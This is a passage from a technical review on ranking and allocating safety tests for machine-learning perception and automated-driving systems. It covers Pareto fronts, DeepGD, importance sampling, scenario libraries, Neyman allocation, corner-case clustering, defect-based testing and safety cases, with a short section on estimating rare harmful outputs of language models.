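All four cases in the table are on the front, so the front doesn't help rank them. The truck has the highest rarity and severity, the sign has the highest uncertainty and boundary nearness, and each of the remaining two beats every other case on at least one measure, though not always the same one. Adding measures makes it less likely that one case dominates another. If two cases have independent random scores, the chance that a particular one dominates the other is 1 in 4 with two measures and 1 in 16 with four.

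Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, apply the idea to whole sets of test images instead of single ones. They look for sets with a high average Gini score, so that the model is likely to fail, and high diversity, so that the failures have different causes. For diversity, they describe each image by a vector of features from a standard network and calculate

diversity = det(F Fᵀ)

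where the rows of F are the vectors. This is the square of the volume that the vectors span. For two vectors of length one, it is 1 if they are at right angles and only 0.03 if the angle between them is 10 degrees. Twenty nearly identical printed vans would therefore make a poor set.

The search starts with 700 random sets of, say, 100 images. In each of 300 rounds, the program combines parts of good sets, replaces some images that have low Gini scores and add little diversity, and keeps the best sets. This produces a front of sets, ranging from very uncertain to very diverse. The program then picks the set closest to an ideal point, which combines the highest Gini score and the highest diversity found on the front.

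That last step brings back the problem of scales. The published formula adds the squared gaps in Gini and diversity directly, although Gini can't exceed 1 and the diversity scores in one of the paper's examples are 13 and 18. Unless the program rescales the two measures first, diversity will largely decide the choice.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested DeepGD on six combinations of network and image dataset, counting each group of similar errors as one fault. With 100 images, DeepGD found on average two percentage points more of the faults, and at most four, than the second-best of the methods that need no access to the network's internals. The second-best method varied between combinations, which is a reason to choose DeepGD when a team doesn't know in advance which method would suit its model. The comparison may favour DeepGD a little, because its diversity score and the grouping of errors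 used features from the same standard network.

DeepGD has no objective for severity. A team could add one, but the Pareto front would contain more sets, and someone would still have to choose among them.

### Estimating risk in real units

The remaining approach is to stop treating the four measures as equals. Rarity, uncertainty and boundary nearness are all signs that the model may fail, so a team can use them to estimate the probability of failure, and only then multiply by exposure and severity. With labelled test cases, it could fit a logistic regression:

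p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = a + b₁ × rarity + b₂ × uncertainty + b₃ × boundary nearness

This deals with several of the difficulties. The units no longer matter, because if every uncertainty halves, b₂ doubles and p stays the same. If two measures carry the same information, the fit divides the effect between them instead of counting it twice. Rarity in the data affects only p, and exposure on the road is a separate factor in the product.

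The truck remains a problem. If the labelled cases are mostly ordinary images, on which low uncertainty usually means a correct answer, the regression will probably give the truck a low chance of failure. For rare and severe cases, the team should replace the estimate with a small trial. Suppose the detector misses four of ten overturned trucks, and the other numbers come from the regression, driving records and simulation:

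| Case | Failure probability | Encounters per million km | Average harm per failure | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user at dusk | 0.1 | 20 | 300 | 600 |
| Overturned truck | 0.4 | 0.2 | 500 | 40 |
| Faded speed sign | 0.3 | 100 | 1 | 30 |
| Cow painted on a van | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The multiplication only makes sense if the harm column measures a real quantity, such as expected injury costs. Reliability engineers have long calculated part of this product. PTC's *Criticality Assessment Methods*, a help page for analysis software, multiplies a failure's rate by the probability of its effect and by the operating time, which gives the expected number of harmful events. An engineer who doesn't want to put a price on injuries could calculate that number separately for each severity tier.

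*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* recommends replacing single values with ranges and running many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. The research group behind the paper is developing a tool for this, so it has an interest in recommending the method. However, the paper acknowledges that such methods can also leave out an important factor, and that years may pass before anyone learns whether an estimate was right.

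Ranges are especially useful for the truck. If its exposure could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate, its risk is anywhere from 4 to 400. With the other estimates unchanged, the wheelchair user ranks first across that range, but the truck may rank above or below the sign. To find out which, the team would need better records of how often cars encounter overturned trucks, since testing the detector on more of them wouldn't narrow this range.

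## Turning scores into a test plan

However a team combines its measures, the result is a ranking. A test plan must also set how many tests to run on each kind of scene, such as overturned trucks, faded signs and ordinary traffic. Those numbers depend on whether the team wants to find failures to fix or to estimate the remaining risk.

### Finding failures and estimating risk

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding failures and estimating risk as separate tasks, and splits the first into finding any failure and finding the most likely one. An engineer looking for failures should test the cases most likely to fail. To estimate risk, the engineer also has to run cases that will probably pass, because they make up most driving.

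Suppose a detector fails on 60 of the 100 images at the top of a ranking. The team has 60 failures to study, but it can't estimate the detector's failure rate on the road because it has no results from the rest of the list. A random sample of road images would allow that estimate but provide few failures to study. If the detector is right on 99% of images, labelling 100 of them will reveal about one error. *DeepSample* (2024) cites this low yield as the reason some researchers stopped choosing test images to match normal use.

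One test plan can, to some extent, both find failures and estimate how often they occur. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) proposes DeepEST, which deliberately samples more mispredictions and still gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a team will find failures, including the most likely one, while estimating the probability of failure. Such methods work only if the team can correct for testing some cases more often than they occur.

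### Importance sampling

The standard correction is importance sampling. The team tests critical scenarios more often than the car would meet them, then gives each result a weight that undoes the exaggeration:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) Σ (p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)) × result of test i

Here p(x) is how often scenario x occurs on the road, q(x) is how often the team tests it, and the result is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. To estimate harm instead of crashes, the team can replace the 1 with the severity of the crash.

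Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is dangerously close, and a team uses close cut-ins in half of its 200 tests. The car crashes in 30 of the 100 close tests and in none of the others. Each close test has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 30 × 0.002 / 200 = 0.0003, or three crashes in 10,000 cut-ins. Without the weights, the estimate would be 30/200 = 0.15, which is 500 times as high.

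The estimate can be badly wrong if the team neglects scenarios in which the car also fails. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the weights of such scenarios can become extremely large. If the team had run only two of its 200 tests on ordinary cut-ins, each of those two would have had a weight of about 100, and a crash in either would have added about 0.5 to the estimated crash rate. If neither had ended in a crash, the estimate would have looked precise, although the team would have known almost nothing about ordinary cut-ins.

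### A scenario library

In *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II*, Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019) used the significance score from Part I to decide which scenarios to oversample. The score multiplies a scenario's exposure by its difficulty. Since they had little public data on automated cars, they calculated the difficulty with a surrogate, a simple simulated driver fitted to human driving.

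Each cut-in scenario specified the gap and the speed difference at the moment the other vehicle crossed the lane marking. Exposure estimates came from 414,770 cut-ins recorded around Ann Arbor, Michigan. Of 3,420 possible scenarios, 184 scored high enough to enter the library. The test plan drew 95% of the tests from the library, in proportion to each scenario's score, and spread the other 5% evenly over the remaining scenarios.

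They compared this plan with tests drawn at random from normal traffic, and counted how many each needed for the same precision. Both the traffic and the automated car were simulated:

| Situation | What counted as a failure | Tests drawn from normal traffic | Tests using the library | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | A crash | 96,300 | 51 | About 1,900 times |
| Motorway exit | Missing the exit | 660,000 | 2,600 | About 255 times |
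| Following another car | A crash | 18.75 million | 50 | 375,000 times |

These savings depend on the surrogate having trouble in the same scenarios as the car under test. On average, only two or three of the 51 cut-in tests would fall outside the library. By the formula, a single crash in an outside scenario that accounts for one cut-in in 1,000 would have pushed the estimated crash rate above 100%. A follow-up, *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), adapts the library to the car under test, because the surrogate usually differs from the real car and can produce a poor library.

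The score also leaves out severity, although ISO 26262, the standard that inspired Feng and colleagues, includes it. Their crash estimates count a scrape the same as a fatal collision.

### Dividing tests between groups

A team may not know the exposure of every individual scenario, but it can often estimate the exposure of broad groups, such as pedestrians at night. In stratified sampling, it tests each group separately and adds up the results in proportion to the groups' shares of traffic. To estimate total risk as precisely as possible, it should divide its tests in proportion to

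share of traffic × severity × √(f(1 − f))

where f is the group's failure rate. The square root is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result. It is largest when f is 0.5 and falls to zero when the car always passes or always fails, because further tests would then teach the team nothing.

| | Ordinary traffic | Corner cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Failure rate f | 0.001 | 0.2 |
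| Severity | 1 | 10 |
| √(f(1 − f)) | 0.032 | 0.400 |
| Product of share, severity and root | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Share of tests | 44% | 56% |

The corner cases get 56% of the tests although they make up 1% of the traffic. If the team ignored severity, the corner cases would get 11%.

With 1,000 tests, this split gives an estimated total risk of 0.021 per encounter, with a standard error of about 0.002. If the team divided the tests in proportion to traffic, only ten would go to corner cases and the standard error would be 0.013. The team would then need about 32 times as many tests to get the same precision. An equal split would be almost as precise as the best one, so the inputs to the formula don't have to be exact.

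Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation, which *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) traces to a 1934 paper by Neyman. The usual version, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes, multiplies a group's size by its standard deviation, without the extra weight for severity. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) shows that if such a weight exactly offsets a group's rarity, the best split depends only on the standard deviations. In the table, that would happen at a severity of 99, and the corner cases would get 93% of the tests.

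The gain is smaller when the groups resemble each other. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) grouped exam questions by how uncertain a smaller model was about them, then estimated a larger model's accuracy. Compared with plain random sampling, dividing the tests equally or by group size cut the mean squared error by about 9%, and an approximate version of Neyman's rule cut it by 16.3%.

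The formula requires the failure rates that the tests are supposed to measure. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI, suggests running a small pilot first and using its results to allocate the rest of the budget. This is risky when failures are rare. If ordinary traffic has a failure rate of 0.001, a pilot of 100 ordinary tests has a 90% chance of containing no failures, and the formula would then give every remaining test to the corner cases. If the pilot contained one failure, the estimated rate would be ten times too high, and the corner cases would get only 29% of the remaining tests.

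*TS-Neyman* reduces this problem by drawing plausible values for each group's spread instead of relying on the first estimate, so it keeps testing groups whose spread is still uncertain. Simpler precautions are to reserve a minimum number of tests for every group or to replace an observed rate of zero with the 3/n bound.

### Rare outputs of language models

Developers of language models have the same difficulty, because a model may answer billions of queries after a test on a few thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful output, even if none appears. They fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extend it to predict the probability for the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86%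 of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. They did not study how the forecasts hold up when users start asking different kinds of questions. Later work often uses importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, and estimates probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 outputs. Ordinary sampling of that size would usually produce no harmful output. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model and shift their samples towards unfinished answers that seem likely to become harmful. Such methods are still needed, because *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's method of simulating deployment loses resolution when events are rare enough.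 *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adds a way to grade estimates as small as one in a billion, where an underestimate can hide a real failure and an overestimate can waste auditors' time.

### Why the top of a ranking repeats itself

A team that only wants to find failures could start at the top of its ranking, but similar cases get similar scores. If one printed van ranks near the top, the other nineteen will probably be next to it. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that automated searches for failures also often converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe one.

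*Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* shows how repetitive generated corner cases can be. The researchers trained a simulated vehicle to crash into an automated car on a motorway. Crashes occurred in about 29% of runs, compared with about one in a million in normal simulated traffic. The researchers collected around 50,000 crashes, and most were variations on one event, in which the automated car drove straight ahead and the other vehicle hit it at some angle.

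To find the rest, they clustered the crashes:

1. They described each crash by the positions, speed difference and headings of the two vehicles just before impact.
2. They compressed these numbers into two dimensions, so that similar crashes lay close together.
3. One clustering algorithm separated the dense majority from the scattered minority.
4. Another divided the minority into four clusters.

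One recommendation is to test both typical cases, which lie near the centre of a cluster, and outliers, which resemble few other cases. The less common cases included crashes in which both vehicles moved into the same lane at once. In another cluster, the automated car changed lanes to avoid a vehicle cutting in and was hit from behind by a third vehicle.

In a second experiment, the attacking vehicle could use only manoeuvres that appeared in recorded human driving. Most of the 1,627 resulting crashes involved aggressive cut-ins or conflicts over a lane. They showed that the automated car was poor at avoiding sideways collisions, especially during lane changes, a weakness that engineers could repair.

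The clusters depend on how the team describes its cases. A few crashes stood out as unusual when the data covered only the last second or two before impact, but almost all of them did when it covered 15 seconds. Cluster size doesn't indicate exposure, because it reflects what the attacking vehicle learned to do. The clustering also ignores severity, so a team should include the most severe case from each cluster as well as the typical one.

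Practitioners also complain that corner cases lack variety. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) reports a survey of 100 people who test automated driving systems, 59% of them from research institutes. In answers to follow-up questions about the shortcomings of current testing, 58.9% mentioned too little diversity in corner cases, and 50.7% mentioned the gap between simulation and reality. One respondent wanted combinations such as a black animal crossing in front of a fast car in fog at night.

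The percentages come from a small group, partly recruited through the researchers' contacts, so they may not represent the whole industry. But slightly more than half of the complaints about diversity came from companies, which suggests the problem isn't confined to academic research.

### Defect-based testing

Clustering adds variety only among cases that a team already has. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose a process for finding what is missing. It borrows from software testing the idea that a good test is one that could reveal a particular type of defect:

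1. Choose a measure of the test data, and identify the type of defect it could reveal.
2. Apply the measure, and collect new data if the result is below the target.
3. Run the model on the new data. If performance drops, the new tests have exposed a weakness.
4. Repeat with a different measure.

Sahu and Carlan tried the process on a network that outlines railway tracks in images taken from trains and trams. They measured the share of all pairs of labels, such as "rain" and "tram track", that occur together somewhere in the test data. The data contained 712 of 714 pairs, or 99.7%. The labels covered sunny, rainy and cloudy weather but not fog, so the missing fog did not lower the score. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

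Snow was the missing condition for a network that recognises stop signs. Artificial snow raised the share of stop signs it missed from 3.33% to 32.6%. Sahu and Carlan then added a monitor that rejects images unlike the network's training images. The network missed 7.9% of the stop signs in the snowy images that the monitor accepted. The car would still need a safe way to handle the rejected images.

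These results show which conditions deserve more tests, but the 32.6% isn't an estimate of how often the car will miss stop signs. If 2% of the stop signs it met were in snow like this, the overall miss rate would be 0.98 × 3.33% + 0.02 × 32.6% = 3.9%.

Step 3 also favors any image that makes the network fail, even an unrealistic one. Sahu and Carlan created images with combinations of neuron activations that their test data lacked, and the network missed 98.33% of the stop signs in those images. They say that engineers should check whether artificial cases like adversarial images could occur in the operational design domain. They used artificial fog and snow only because collecting real images takes so much work, and they leave open whether artificial data are good enough.

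Another weakness of pair coverage, which they acknowledge, is that a single image is enough to cover a pair. One image of a snowy stop sign would have satisfied the measure without showing how often the network fails in snow.

### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes the main difficulty as the gap between the failure rate a team measures and the rate in operation. Statistics can close only part of this gap. The team also has to argue that its list of operating conditions is complete enough, that the test data represent those conditions and that the labels are accurate.

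In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) found that a single performance figure tends to overstate what a team can safely assume. They trained a network to recognise German traffic signs and looked at construction signs, which signal an automated car to hand control back to its driver. The network recognised 470 of the 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%.

They first allowed for the small number of images. With r successes and s failures, they divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1:

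- belief: r / (r + s + 2) = 0.975
- disbelief: s / (r + s + 2) = 0.021
- uncertainty: 2 / (r + s + 2) = 0.004

These numbers correspond to a range of plausible values for the true recall, and Herd and Burton use the lower end as a cautious estimate. They then discount the result for secondary doubts. Their belief that the network was well calibrated was 0.995, so they multiplied the belief and disbelief by 0.995 and moved the remainder into uncertainty. They did the same for how well the data covered the operating conditions, trying several levels of coverage:

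| What the estimate takes into account | Cautious estimate of recall |
|---|---|
| Only the count of recognised signs | 98% |
| The number of images | 95.6% |
| Calibration as well | 94% |
| Data coverage of 99% as well | 91% |
| Data coverage of 90% instead | 70% |

(Herd and Burton describe the range behind the 95.6% as a 95% interval, but it matches a 99% interval. A 95% interval would start at about 96.2%.)

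The adjustment for sample size is ordinary statistics. The discounts are closer to judgements, since the network recognised 470 signs whether or not it was well calibrated. Herd and Burton say more experiments are needed to check how well their ranges capture the real statistical uncertainty. Reporting a range is still sensible, especially for corner cases. If two of ten tests fail, the failure rate is 20%, but the same calculation gives a 95% range of about 6% to 52%. With 112 failures in the 561 tests that the earlier allocation would provide, the range is 17% to 23%.

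The safety case should also separate repairing the model from estimating the remaining risk. If engineers used a set of failures to repair the model, its success on those cases shows that the repair worked, but is weak evidence of how it will handle similar cases it has not seen. To estimate the remaining risk, the team needs fresh cases from the same groups.

### When to recompute the scores

A new version of the model can fail in new places, as Waymo's school bus recall showed, so a team has to recompute any score that depends on the model. Other changes affect other parts of the plan:

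| What changed | What the team should recompute |
|---|---|
| The detector, after retraining | Uncertainty, distance to the boundary, density in the detector's own features and failure rates |
| The training data | Rarity, as well as everything above once the team retrains the detector |
| The planner or the brakes | Severity, and which perception errors matter |
| The operating area, hours or top speed | Exposure and severity |

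Retraining also changes the allocation of tests. If it cuts the failure rate of the corner cases in the earlier example from 0.2 to 0.02, their share of the tests falls from 56% to 31%.

With importance sampling, outdated scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, provided that the exposures are right and every scenario still has some chance of being tested. Outdated scores do more damage in a plan that tests only the top-ranked cases, because it never tests lower-ranked cases that the new model has started to get wrong.

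The operating environment can also change while the model stays the same. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* warns that assumptions about it may become invalid, and recommends refining the safety argument after deployment. Sahu and Carlan likewise expect teams to keep adding test data throughout a system's life.
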